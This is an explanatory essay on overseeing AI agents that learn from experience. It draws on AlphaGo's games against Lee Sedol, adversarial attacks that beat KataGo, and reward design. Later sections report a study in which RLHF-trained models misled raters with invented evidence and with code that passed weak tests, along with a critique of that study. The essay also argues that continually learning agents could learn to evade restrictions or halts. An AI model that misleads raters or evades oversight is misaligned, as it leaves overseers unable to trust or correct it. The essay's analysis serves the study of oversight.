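# Oversight of AI agents that reason and plan in ways humans do not share

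## Agents that learn from experience instead of from people

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It may play a board game, write and run software, manage a warehouse or steer a robot arm. The person or group responsible for the agent, called the overseer, has to judge its work, correct it, and stop it when things go wrong. This is manageable while the agent does roughly what a competent person would do, for roughly the reasons a person would give, but it gets much harder once the agent has worked out its own methods.

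The language models behind today's chatbots learned first from human writing, so they start from human ways of doing things. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should instead learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver was then a leading researcher at Google DeepMind, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. They argue that these agents, which they call experiential agents, will find strategies no person would have thought of. If they are right about the strategies, the people in charge of these agents will regularly face unexpected actions, taken for reasons they cannot reconstruct, and will have to decide whether to allow them.

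### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a program runs the heating in a house. Every hour it reads the temperature and the clock, then either fires the boiler or leaves it off. The program is the agent, and firing the boiler is an action. After each hour the program receives a number called the reward, which might be minus one if the boiler burned gas and minus five if people were up and the house was cold. Nobody tells the program when to fire the boiler. It tries different actions and shifts towards those that led to higher total reward. The rule it uses to pick its next action is its policy. In a modern agent the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and the agent learns by adjusting them.

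The trouble is that rewards come late. Firing the boiler at five in the morning costs a point at once and does nobody any good until seven. Agents cope with this by learning a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation or action. Suppose the program's estimate for a cold house at five o'clock is −10. It fires the boiler, loses one point, and an hour later has a warming house, a situation with an estimate of −3. The point lost and the new estimate add up to −4, which is better than −10, so the program moves its old estimate part of the way towards −4. If it moves a tenth of the way, the new figure is −9.4. In symbols, with V for the estimated value, r for the reward, and α for the fraction of the way to move:

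V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + V(next) − V(now)]

After enough mornings, the program's estimate for five o'clock includes the benefit of a warm breakfast later on. Sutton published this method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988, and it later helped a program play backgammon better than people do. The estimate is only a number, −9.4, with no record of breakfast, so an owner who looked it up would learn how good the program's prospects were but not why.

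An agent can also learn a world model, which predicts what its actions will cause. The heating program might learn that running the boiler for an hour raises the temperature by two degrees on a mild day and one degree on a freezing day. It can then plan by testing different sequences of actions in the model and picking the best one before burning any gas.

### What people supply to a language model

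Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people. Human raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and further training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they pick. This too is reinforcement learning, but the reward is based on a rater's opinion. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" because the rater judges the action before anyone knows its consequences. For example, a doctor rates a chatbot's advice on insomnia, and nobody later checks whether the patient slept.

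Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model can use earlier steps in later ones. An overseer can read the steps too, but may not be able to rely on them fully.

Silver and Sutton point out that human data made much of the older reinforcement learning toolkit unnecessary. Raters' opinions replaced the value function, human text reduced the need to explore, and human-style reasoning made world models less pressing. Overseers stand to lose if the field returns to the older methods, because agents would then use learned numbers where they now use human judgement and human language.

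Some AI systems already learn from both people and experience. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs from human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a mechanical proof checker. Models that write software learn partly from the results of running their code. Silver and Sutton want agents to rely much more on experience.

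### The four changes

They first propose that agents should operate in long streams of experience. A chatbot handles one conversation and carries little over to the next. An experiential agent would run for months or years and adapt as it went. It might be a health assistant that follows someone's sleep and exercise through a wearable device, or a science agent that searches for a new material. A single step may do no good, or even some harm, and still serve the goal, as in the small example of the boiler at five in the morning. Such steps are hard to judge for an overseer who looks at one step at a time.

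Agents that keep learning while in use are also harder to inspect. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton complains that a language model's weights never change once people are using it. (Javed grants an exception for the code editor Cursor, whose makers update its autocompletion model from batches of user data.) But frozen weights make inspection easier, because an inspector who tests a model knows that the same model will still be in use days later. An agent that keeps learning may have changed since it was tested.

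Next, agents should act in the world and observe it directly, whereas a chatbot mostly exchanges text with a user. They would operate computers, run experiments, and point telescopes. Silver and Sutton distinguish "human-friendly" actions, which use the same screens and buttons as people, from "machine-friendly" ones, which execute code or call other programs. A person can watch an agent fill in a web form, but calls between programs leave at most a log, which the person has to know how to read.

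Silver and Sutton also want to replace human prejudgement with grounded rewards, which the agent's designers compute from something measurable in the world, such as an exam result, a resting heart rate, the carbon dioxide in the air or the strength of a material. People can still supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty does so, because the report measures a consequence, whereas an expert who predicts a good cake from the recipe is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human ratings limits what the agent can learn, because raters cannot reward a strategy whose merit they fail to see. They also sketch a way for users to adjust which measurements count.

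The last change, in how agents think, bears most directly on oversight. Silver and Sutton consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation. An agent could learn more efficient ways of thinking from experience, and these might use other symbols or continuous quantities inside the network. They also worry that an agent that imitates human thought will inherit human mistakes. Such an agent might have explained a physical problem by spirits five thousand years ago and by Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world, and an agent would have to do the same. One way is to plan with a world model. For example, the health assistant could predict how a recommendation to join a gym would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and choose its advice accordingly.

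A plan that runs through a world model could be quite readable if the model predicts things people have words for, like hours of sleep, but reasoning in a network's internal quantities is unreadable from the start. Silver and Sutton say only that their agents will not reason *solely* in human terms, so a language model might still choose or assess the steps of a plan. Sutton and Javed go further in the interview. They want agents to form their own abstractions, the units in which a world model makes its predictions, and Sutton holds that nobody can say in advance what the right ones are. Javed compares such agents to elite athletes, who have private names for particular movements, or no names at all. If the abstractions are the agent's own, planning with a world model becomes as hard to read as any other kind of reasoning.

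By their account, that stage has not arrived. Sutton tells Sequoia Capital that no system yet learns a model and then plans with it. This is too strong, because MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program that Silver worked on, planned with a learned model in Go, chess and Atari video games, and Silver and Sutton cite it in their paper. Javed's amendment, that no system has learned a model and planned with it using abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

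### What Silver and Sutton concede

Silver and Sutton briefly acknowledge that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks. They write that agents acting on their own over long periods will by default give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and so require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". They add that systems that no longer learn from human data or think in human ways may be harder to interpret. They call for more research but propose no method of inspection to replace the one being lost.

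They do claim some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can work around broken hardware, and can notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change course. Users can correct a bad reward before it does too much damage. Physical experience also takes time (a drug trial cannot finish overnight), which may naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

The time needed to gather experience slows an agent's learning only when that experience is physical. AlphaProof gathered its hundred million proofs inside a computer. An agent that can learn to get around a faulty component could also learn to get around a restriction, because both lower its reward and it has no reason to treat them differently unless someone designs it to. An agent may also be able to notice people's distress, but people show distress only after they have seen that something is wrong.

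### Who is building such agents

Both men now have companies. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. The investor Geordie Rose, a friend of Silver's, set it up in November 2025, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Company filings show that Silver became a director on 16 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). On 27 April 2026, Muvija M of Reuters reported that Ineffable had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, in Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major sale of shares). The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia and Google took part. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, and a government fund added an undisclosed sum. By September, Kahn reported, the company had hired six senior people as "cofounders", four of them from DeepMind.

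It is not entirely clear how much human data the company intends to do without. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes an agent with no pre-training and no imitation, which learns everything from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* makes a weaker claim, that the systems do not learn *only* from existing data. If the investor's description is right, the agent would start with no human language, so it would have no readable chain of thought unless someone added one. A purpose-built world also suggests a simulation, which can run as fast as the computers allow, so the pace of real-world events would mostly stop limiting how fast the agent learns.

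Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab, a Canadian company, in July 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Press reports of the launch give no funding figure. Sutton announced that the long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (weights) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts of power (quoted in The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). Javed says this is impossible with current memory chips but might become possible in five to ten years. In the design, which Sutton outlined in a 2025 conference talk, *The Oak Architecture*, every component keeps learning and the agent continually creates new abstractions.

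Oak Lab's founders are less concerned about human data than Ineffable's investor is. They distrust simulators that people build, because the world is so much larger than any program that imitates it, but Javed would allow any amount of pre-training as long as the agent keeps learning afterward. Their agent might therefore start with human concepts and gradually replace them, so an overseer who understood it in its first month might not understand it in its twelfth.

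### Foreseeing, following and evaluating

People who say they do not understand an agent may mean different things. Suppose a program turns on a home's boiler at three in the morning, which surprises the owner. She did not *foresee* the action. If she looks at the program's plan and finds a forecast of hard frost, she can *follow* the reasoning. If the plan is a mass of numbers, she cannot follow it, but she may still be able to *evaluate* the result from the temperature at breakfast and the month's gas bill.

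Any of these abilities can exist without the others. A driver can often predict which road a navigation app will choose without knowing how it searches. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can establish that a theorem is true even when no mathematician understands the idea behind it. And someone may follow every step of an argument for a new pension policy but be unable to tell for thirty years whether the policy worked.

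Being unable to predict an agent's actions is the least serious limit on an overseer's understanding. She can no longer approve an action because it is the one she would have taken herself, but she can still ask for the plan, read the reasoning, check the outcome, or restrict the agent to steps she can undo. People accept this limit when they consult an expert, and anyone who could predict every move of a superhuman chess program would play as well as the program does. When AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the Go professionals watching in 2016, they had at least failed to foresee it.

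The overseer loses more when she cannot follow the agent's reasoning. She can no longer catch a bad plan by reading it before it runs, or notice that a good result came about by unacceptable means. She can still test results, if a trustworthy test exists, and limit what the agent can do. If she cannot evaluate the results either, she can no longer test them or correct the reward, because she has nothing to base the correction on. Other AI systems might help her judge. Otherwise, she can only limit the agent or shut it off, without knowing whether she is preventing a disaster or losing a discovery.

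It helps to distinguish feedback from oversight, because limits and off switches do not depend on how the agent learns. Feedback is whatever trains the agent, such as a rating, an exam score or a gas bill. Oversight also includes inspecting, restricting and stopping the agent. Silver and Sutton argue against relying on one kind of human feedback, but their argument does not require removing the boiler's safety cut-out. A chatbot can also collect millions of ratings without anyone inspecting it.

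Oversight and training are harder to separate when an agent never stops learning, because halting the agent also gives it an experience to learn from. If the halt reduces its reward, learning will favour whatever makes halts rarer, which could be better behaviour or behaviour that the overseer is less likely to notice.

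## How AlphaGo found move 37 and how people judged it

Go is useful for studying how well people judge an agent that plays better than they do, because nobody disputes who won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who surrounds more of the board wins. DeepMind also published how its Go program, AlphaGo, works, so outsiders can trace how it came to play moves like move 37.

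A typical position in Go offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. Strong players manage by judging positions at a glance. David Silver recalls in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody knew how to program that kind of judgement. In 2000 the best program lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

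*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combines two neural networks with a search. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an online server, until it could predict the next human move 57% of the time. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, DeepMind first had a copy of the policy network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted the copy to favour moves that led to wins. The reward was plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, whatever the margin. The improved copy then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game.

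AlphaGo tested its options by simulation. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already explored until it reaches a position near the edge of what the program has examined. The program evaluates that position with the value network, and also by playing the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy. It averages the two results and credits the average to every move along the way. At each step, a simulation takes the move with the highest score:

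score = Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The bonus u sends the search first to moves a person would probably play, and it shrinks as the search tries them. In full,

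u = c × P × √T / (1 + N)

where T is the number of simulations that have passed through the position so far and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5 when AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move that the most simulations have tried.

The improved copy of the policy network won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original worked better as the source of the prior. Silver and colleagues presume this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the copy concentrated on a single move. AlphaGo therefore used predictions of human play to choose which moves to explore and results from self-play to evaluate them.

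The search can still select a move that people would almost never play. Suppose a position has only two candidate moves. The policy network gives the strange move a prior of 0.0001 and the ordinary move nearly all the rest. Simulations through the ordinary move always return 0.10, a 55% chance of winning. The strange move would return 0.20, or 60%, but the search treats its value as zero until it tries the move.

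| Simulations so far | Ordinary move (Q + u) | Strange move (Q + u) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 |
| 40,000 | 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 |
| 60,000 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.20 + 0.00 = 0.20 |

The strange move's bonus grows until the search first visits it, because T rises while N stays at zero. At about 58,000 simulations, its score overtakes the ordinary move's and the search visits it for the first time. The result is 0.20, so the search keeps visiting it. By about 117,000 simulations it has more visits than the ordinary move, so AlphaGo would play it. During the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that the program could evaluate 10,000 positions a second. At that rate, 117,000 simulations would take roughly twelve seconds.

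If the search had stopped at 50,000 simulations, AlphaGo would have played the ordinary move without trying the strange one. Luck also matters, because real evaluations vary. If the strange move's first result had been as low as 0.05, the search would not have tried it again until about 75,000 simulations.

Anyone with access to the program can print these numbers after a move, along with the moves the search predicted would follow. Silver and colleagues did this for an informal game against Fan, who said afterwards that he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted to the one he had played. The printout shows a player the predicted moves and the estimated chance of winning, but it contains no reason for the move that the player could apply to other positions.

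### Game 2 and move 37

Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, played AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016 and lost the first game. In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played Black. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent down towards the edge, so the opponent gains territory there and the attacker gains strength in the centre. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, because a shoulder hit on the fourth line was traditionally thought to give the opponent too much territory.

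Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commenting live, called move 37 very surprising and added, "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move," according to Kill Screen's *Just what are we losing to Google's AlphaGo*. Others may have been harsher. During the game, Shenoute relayed comments in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* that the champion Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move, apparently this one. That is hearsay, but it fits what Fan said later. In Google Arts & Culture's *Scene from AlphaGo Movie* (2017), Fan says that no experienced human player would have chosen the move, and that AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance of a person playing it. That probability is the prior in the formula, so AlphaGo's search chose the move despite its own forecast that a human would be very unlikely to play it.

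The value of move 37 took hours to become clear. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes an even game in which commentators could not tell who was ahead. Hassabis said afterwards that his team had lost confidence towards the end because the professionals kept changing their minds, even as AlphaGo's estimate of its chances rose. Lee resigned after 211 moves, more than ten points behind. The same day, Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* that an odd-looking exchange at move 15 made sense after move 37, and that AlphaGo had ended up with ten points of territory in the area.

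AlphaGo won the game, but a win is weak evidence about any one of its 106 moves. Professionals disagreed about why Lee lost. In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Yoo Changhyuk blamed mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. According to Shenoute, Kim Myungwan found almost no mistakes by Lee. If Yoo was right, AlphaGo might also have won with an ordinary move 37.

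Better evidence came in 2019, when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* analyzed the game with KataGo, a strong open-source program. KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. Its analysis assessed the move separately from the result of the game, but KataGo learned by methods much like AlphaGo's, so the two programs could share a mistake. The case for move 37 therefore rests on a win, what players saw in hindsight, and the agreement of a similar program. This is good evidence, but Redmond had none of it when AlphaGo played the move.

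### Game 4 and move 78

Lee also lost the third game, and with it the match. In the fourth, on 13 March, AlphaGo had built a large area in the centre and was doing well when Lee wedged a stone between black ones there with move 78. Redmond called the move brilliant. In the forum post *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude writes that Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had also put the chance of this move at less than one in 10,000.

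In game 2 the search had overcome an equally low prior. Lee's wedge was harder to find because his possible replies lie deeper in the search, where each position gets only a share of the simulations. In the worked example, the search tried the strange move only after 58,000 simulations had passed through the position before it, and a position several moves ahead may never receive that many. AlphaGo had probably examined the wedge very little before Lee played it.

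AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports what Hassabis wrote on Twitter while people were still working out what had happened. He first wrote that the program thought it was doing well until move 87, then clarified that he meant only the value network's output, which was about 70% at move 79 and plunged at move 87. The program's estimate was badly wrong for eight moves, and no one could have detected the error from the number alone.

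AlphaGo then played several strange moves that lost points, probably because its training reward treated a loss by thirty points the same as a loss by one. Once every option looked like a loss, giving up points carried no further penalty, so AlphaGo might try a trick that would work only if Lee blundered. Lee did not blunder, and AlphaGo resigned.

The commentators had trouble recognising these errors. ZME Science (2016) reported that they saw several moves they would ordinarily have called mistakes, but held back because AlphaGo had played very unusual moves before and won. After move 37, the commentators distrusted their own disapproval, but three days later it was correct. AlphaGo's best-known move and its worst moves looked alike to an observer because they all went against what strong players believe, and AlphaGo gave no explanation that would have let a professional tell them apart.

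Game 5 showed that such cases are hard to settle even with access to the program's estimates. In the middle of a fight, AlphaGo made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed a group of its own stones. In *Challenge Match*, his commentary on the game, Fan asks whether this was another critical blunder. He checked AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, found that it had barely changed, and concluded that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game 4. The estimate was above 70% by move 68 and 92% by move 144, and AlphaGo won. Fan still calls the exchange foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game early.

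Fan's check is less reliable than it looks. The estimate was also high at move 79 of game 4, when AlphaGo had just made a mistake. An observer would see a steady estimate whether the program had found something that people had missed or had missed something itself. In game 5, later moves confirmed the estimate, but at move 58 Fan could only have compared his judgement with the program's and decided which to trust.

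Some odd moves are harmless but not brilliant. In 2017 a team of five top professionals played against AlphaGo, and near the end they set a small trap worth a point or two. The game archive in CWI's *AlphaGo* records that AlphaGo gave away far more than that, because it was so far ahead that the points did not affect the result. Anyone who assumed that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning by as much as possible would have called this a blunder. An observer has to know what an agent is rewarded for before calling one of its actions a mistake.

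### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo was first trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind version that used no human games and started from random weights and the rules of the game. A single network produced both the prior probability of each move and the estimated value of the position, and the program no longer played games out to the end to evaluate a position.

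It improved by learning from its own search. In each position of a game against itself, it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then picked a move, favouring those that more simulations had tried. The search usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduced this quantity:

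(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's prediction of it, π is the share of simulations spent on each move, and p is the probability the network gave each move. The first term is small when the network predicts the winner well. The rest is small when the network gives high probability to the moves the search preferred, and neither part uses human opinion.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips against the older program's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same design but used human data, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

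Giving up human games clearly helped AlphaGo Zero, but by less than the score of 100 to 0 suggests, because DeepMind had also improved the network. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added roughly 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Master, which used human data, was about 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was about 330 above Master. The researchers also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

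Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was familiar to human players. Three hours into training, it captured stones greedily, as a human beginner does. By 19 hours, it was playing for territory and influence and keeping its groups of stones alive. It rediscovered common *joseki*, the set sequences that players learn for the corners, presumably because many of them are good moves, but it later dropped some of them. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also play, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. It also learned in an unusual order. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player captures a fleeing group by repeatedly threatening it, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

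The earlier AlphaGo had already changed some human Go theory. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes how it often invaded a corner early in the game, which textbooks discouraged because the usual sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, so it took the territory and conceded less influence. By the time Baker and Fan wrote, at least one professional had tried the idea in an official game. In this case, people could inspect the new method, see why it worked, and use it themselves.

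AlphaGo Zero also gave an overseer no warning when a move would look strange to people. AlphaGo's prior predicted human play, so a prior of one in 10,000 showed that a move would look very strange. AlphaGo Zero's prior predicted the result of its own search, so a move that would shock every professional could have a prior of 90%. To get the warning back, someone would have to train a separate network on human games and run it alongside AlphaGo Zero. That network would measure only how strange a move was, but the match against Lee had shown that strange moves could be good or bad.

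Silver still uses move 37 to make his case. *Is Human Data Enough?*, his April 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview with Fry, lists a segment on the move in its contents. But in their paper, Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and Go without human games and whose new strategies changed how people play both. AlphaZero suits their argument better because AlphaGo had learned from human games which moves to consider.

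### Beating KataGo

Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a program learning only from outcomes gains knowledge it has verified for itself, with no third party to say what is right or wrong. But it verifies this knowledge only in the kinds of position it meets while learning. When a program plays against itself, both sides have the same habits, so large parts of the game may rarely come up.

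Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such a region. They trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. The attacker won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing good Go.

In the best-known form of the attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge number of stones at once. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, which suggests that the weakness comes from something the programs have in common. Human experts learned the attack and could consistently beat superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help.

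The weakness was hard to remove. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), a later study led by team member Tom Tseng, tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap, training it against a succession of new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past all three, mostly with new versions of the same encirclement.

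Despite these results, KataGo will still beat an opponent who plays normally. Its positive evaluation of move 37 concerned a position from an ordinary professional-style game, where its record is a reasonable guide. But its superhuman record came from games in which nobody was steering it towards positions it had rarely seen. An overseer who relies on an agent's record needs to know whether the new situation resembles the ones that produced that record, which is hard to know when the agent has just done something that no person would have done.

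## The argument that human judgement limits what an agent can achieve

Go programs learn from a result that nobody disputes. Many tasks, such as giving health advice, have no final score, so developers ask people to rate the agent's answers instead. Silver and Sutton argue that these ratings usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on what the agent can achieve. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

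1. A rater scores an action before anyone knows its consequences.
2. Training makes the agent favour the actions that score highest.
3. Training therefore never reinforces a strategy that raters undervalue, however well it would have worked.
4. The agent's performance therefore cannot exceed what raters are able to appreciate.

The paper later makes a stronger claim, that agents trained on human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. That doesn't follow, because a rater may well appreciate a discovery that nobody had made before.

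They make a parallel argument about reasoning. An agent that imitates the thinking of any period inherits that period's mistakes, and will remain an "echo chamber" unless it can test those ideas against the world. This is a good argument for running experiments, but a weak one for thinking in non-human ways. The physicists who moved beyond Newtonian mechanics ran experiments, but they thought about the results in human language and mathematics.

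### Three plans for better sleep

Suppose a health agent advises people who sleep badly and can choose from three plans. The familiar plan is a fixed bedtime and no coffee after noon. The novel plan is a schedule of evening walks and late dinners that no doctor would suggest. The impressive plan comes with a personal chart, a breathing exercise and a confident explanation. The numbers below are invented.

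| Plan | How often the agent recommends it at first | Average rating out of 10 | Extra sleep per night after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 7 | 20 minutes |
| Novel | 5% | 4 | 45 minutes |
| Impressive | 15% | 9 | 5 minutes |

Training reinforces a plan when its reward is higher than the agent's current average. If the reward is the rating, the average is 0.80 × 7 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.15 × 9 = 7.15. The impressive plan scores 1.85 points above this average and the novel plan scores 3.15 below it, so training makes the agent more likely to choose the impressive plan. If the reward is extra sleep, the average is 19 minutes. The novel plan gives 26 minutes more than this and the impressive plan gives 14 fewer, so training makes the agent more likely to choose the novel plan.

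Training on ratings leaves this agent's users worse off than if the agent had stuck to the familiar plan. Their average gain falls from 19 minutes to 5. The word "ceiling" understates this harm, because it suggests that the agent improves until it reaches the raters' limit and then stops.

### What raters can recognise

Raters can judge a plan after seeing its results. If the developers ask users how they slept after three months, the novel plan will probably get the best ratings. Silver and Sutton count such reports as grounded rewards, so they object to judging in advance, not to using people as judges. But if the novel plan leaves people tired for the first fortnight, users surveyed after one week would reject it. Some work also has no later consequences worth waiting for. For example, a reader with enough time can judge a summary by comparing it with the original document.

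Training can still reinforce a plan that raters undervalue, because only the order of the scores matters. If raters gave the novel plan 9.1, it would still rank first even if they had underestimated it. Mistakes that differ from rater to rater tend to cancel out when developers average many ratings, so the damage comes from mistakes that raters share, such as relying on the traditional rule that made professionals doubt move 37.

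People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Someone who cannot cut a key can still tell whether it opens a lock. Go players could see the point of AlphaGo's early corner invasions after studying them, although generations of players had not thought of them. An agent trained on ratings can therefore surpass all of its raters, until it reaches improvements that they cannot recognise. That limit depends on how much time, evidence and help the raters have. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, was much easier to appreciate after the game than during it.

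### Ratings that reward persuasion

The impressive plan wins because it appeals to raters, and an agent trained on ratings for long enough may get better at appealing to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect ratings, train a second network called a reward model to imitate the raters, and then train the language model to get high scores from it.

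In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They used the full set, which averaged 34 tests, to determine whether a program was correct.

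People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run tests of their own. Correctness had barely changed, but approval had risen:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
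|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote.

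These results are weaker than they look. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults in the original study, based on a review of its code. The reward models never saw the passage the question was about. The language model saw only the start of it, and in about 86–88% of cases that part did not contain enough information to settle the answer. Because the language model could seldom find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, training could improve little except how the argument sounded. The study's first author told them that the human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information.

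The researchers then reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and received the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the problem did not return. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, but they found that the training code had cut about 35% of the programming prompts and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

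So the 2024 experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products that learned from their users' feedback. The faulty set-up is also relevant to oversight, because someone who rates a strategy she does not understand is in much the same position as a reward model that has not seen the passage. She can assess how convincing the explanation is but not whether it is true.

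Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness directly. These models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The researchers took this as a sign that flaws in the other rewards had led models to exploit human weaknesses.

### Does trial and error find new strategies?

Measuring sleep removes the raters' bias against the novel plan, but the agent still has to try the plan. If the agent initially recommends the plan to one user in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that any of its first 1,000 users will get it.

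When language models train on mathematics problems with known answers, a program marks each answer right or wrong, so no human rater's judgement can limit these models. If human judgement were the only obstacle, they should be finding new methods. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether they do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on a single attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, and pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems it can solve at all.

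In one experiment, training raised the share of practice problems that a model solved in a single attempt from 9.9% to 42.5%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 67.2% to 64.3%. On problems it had not practised, the first figure rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and the second fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Another trained model could solve 19 of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, all of which were among the 23 it could solve before training. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the untrained model's success. When Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 hard problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24.

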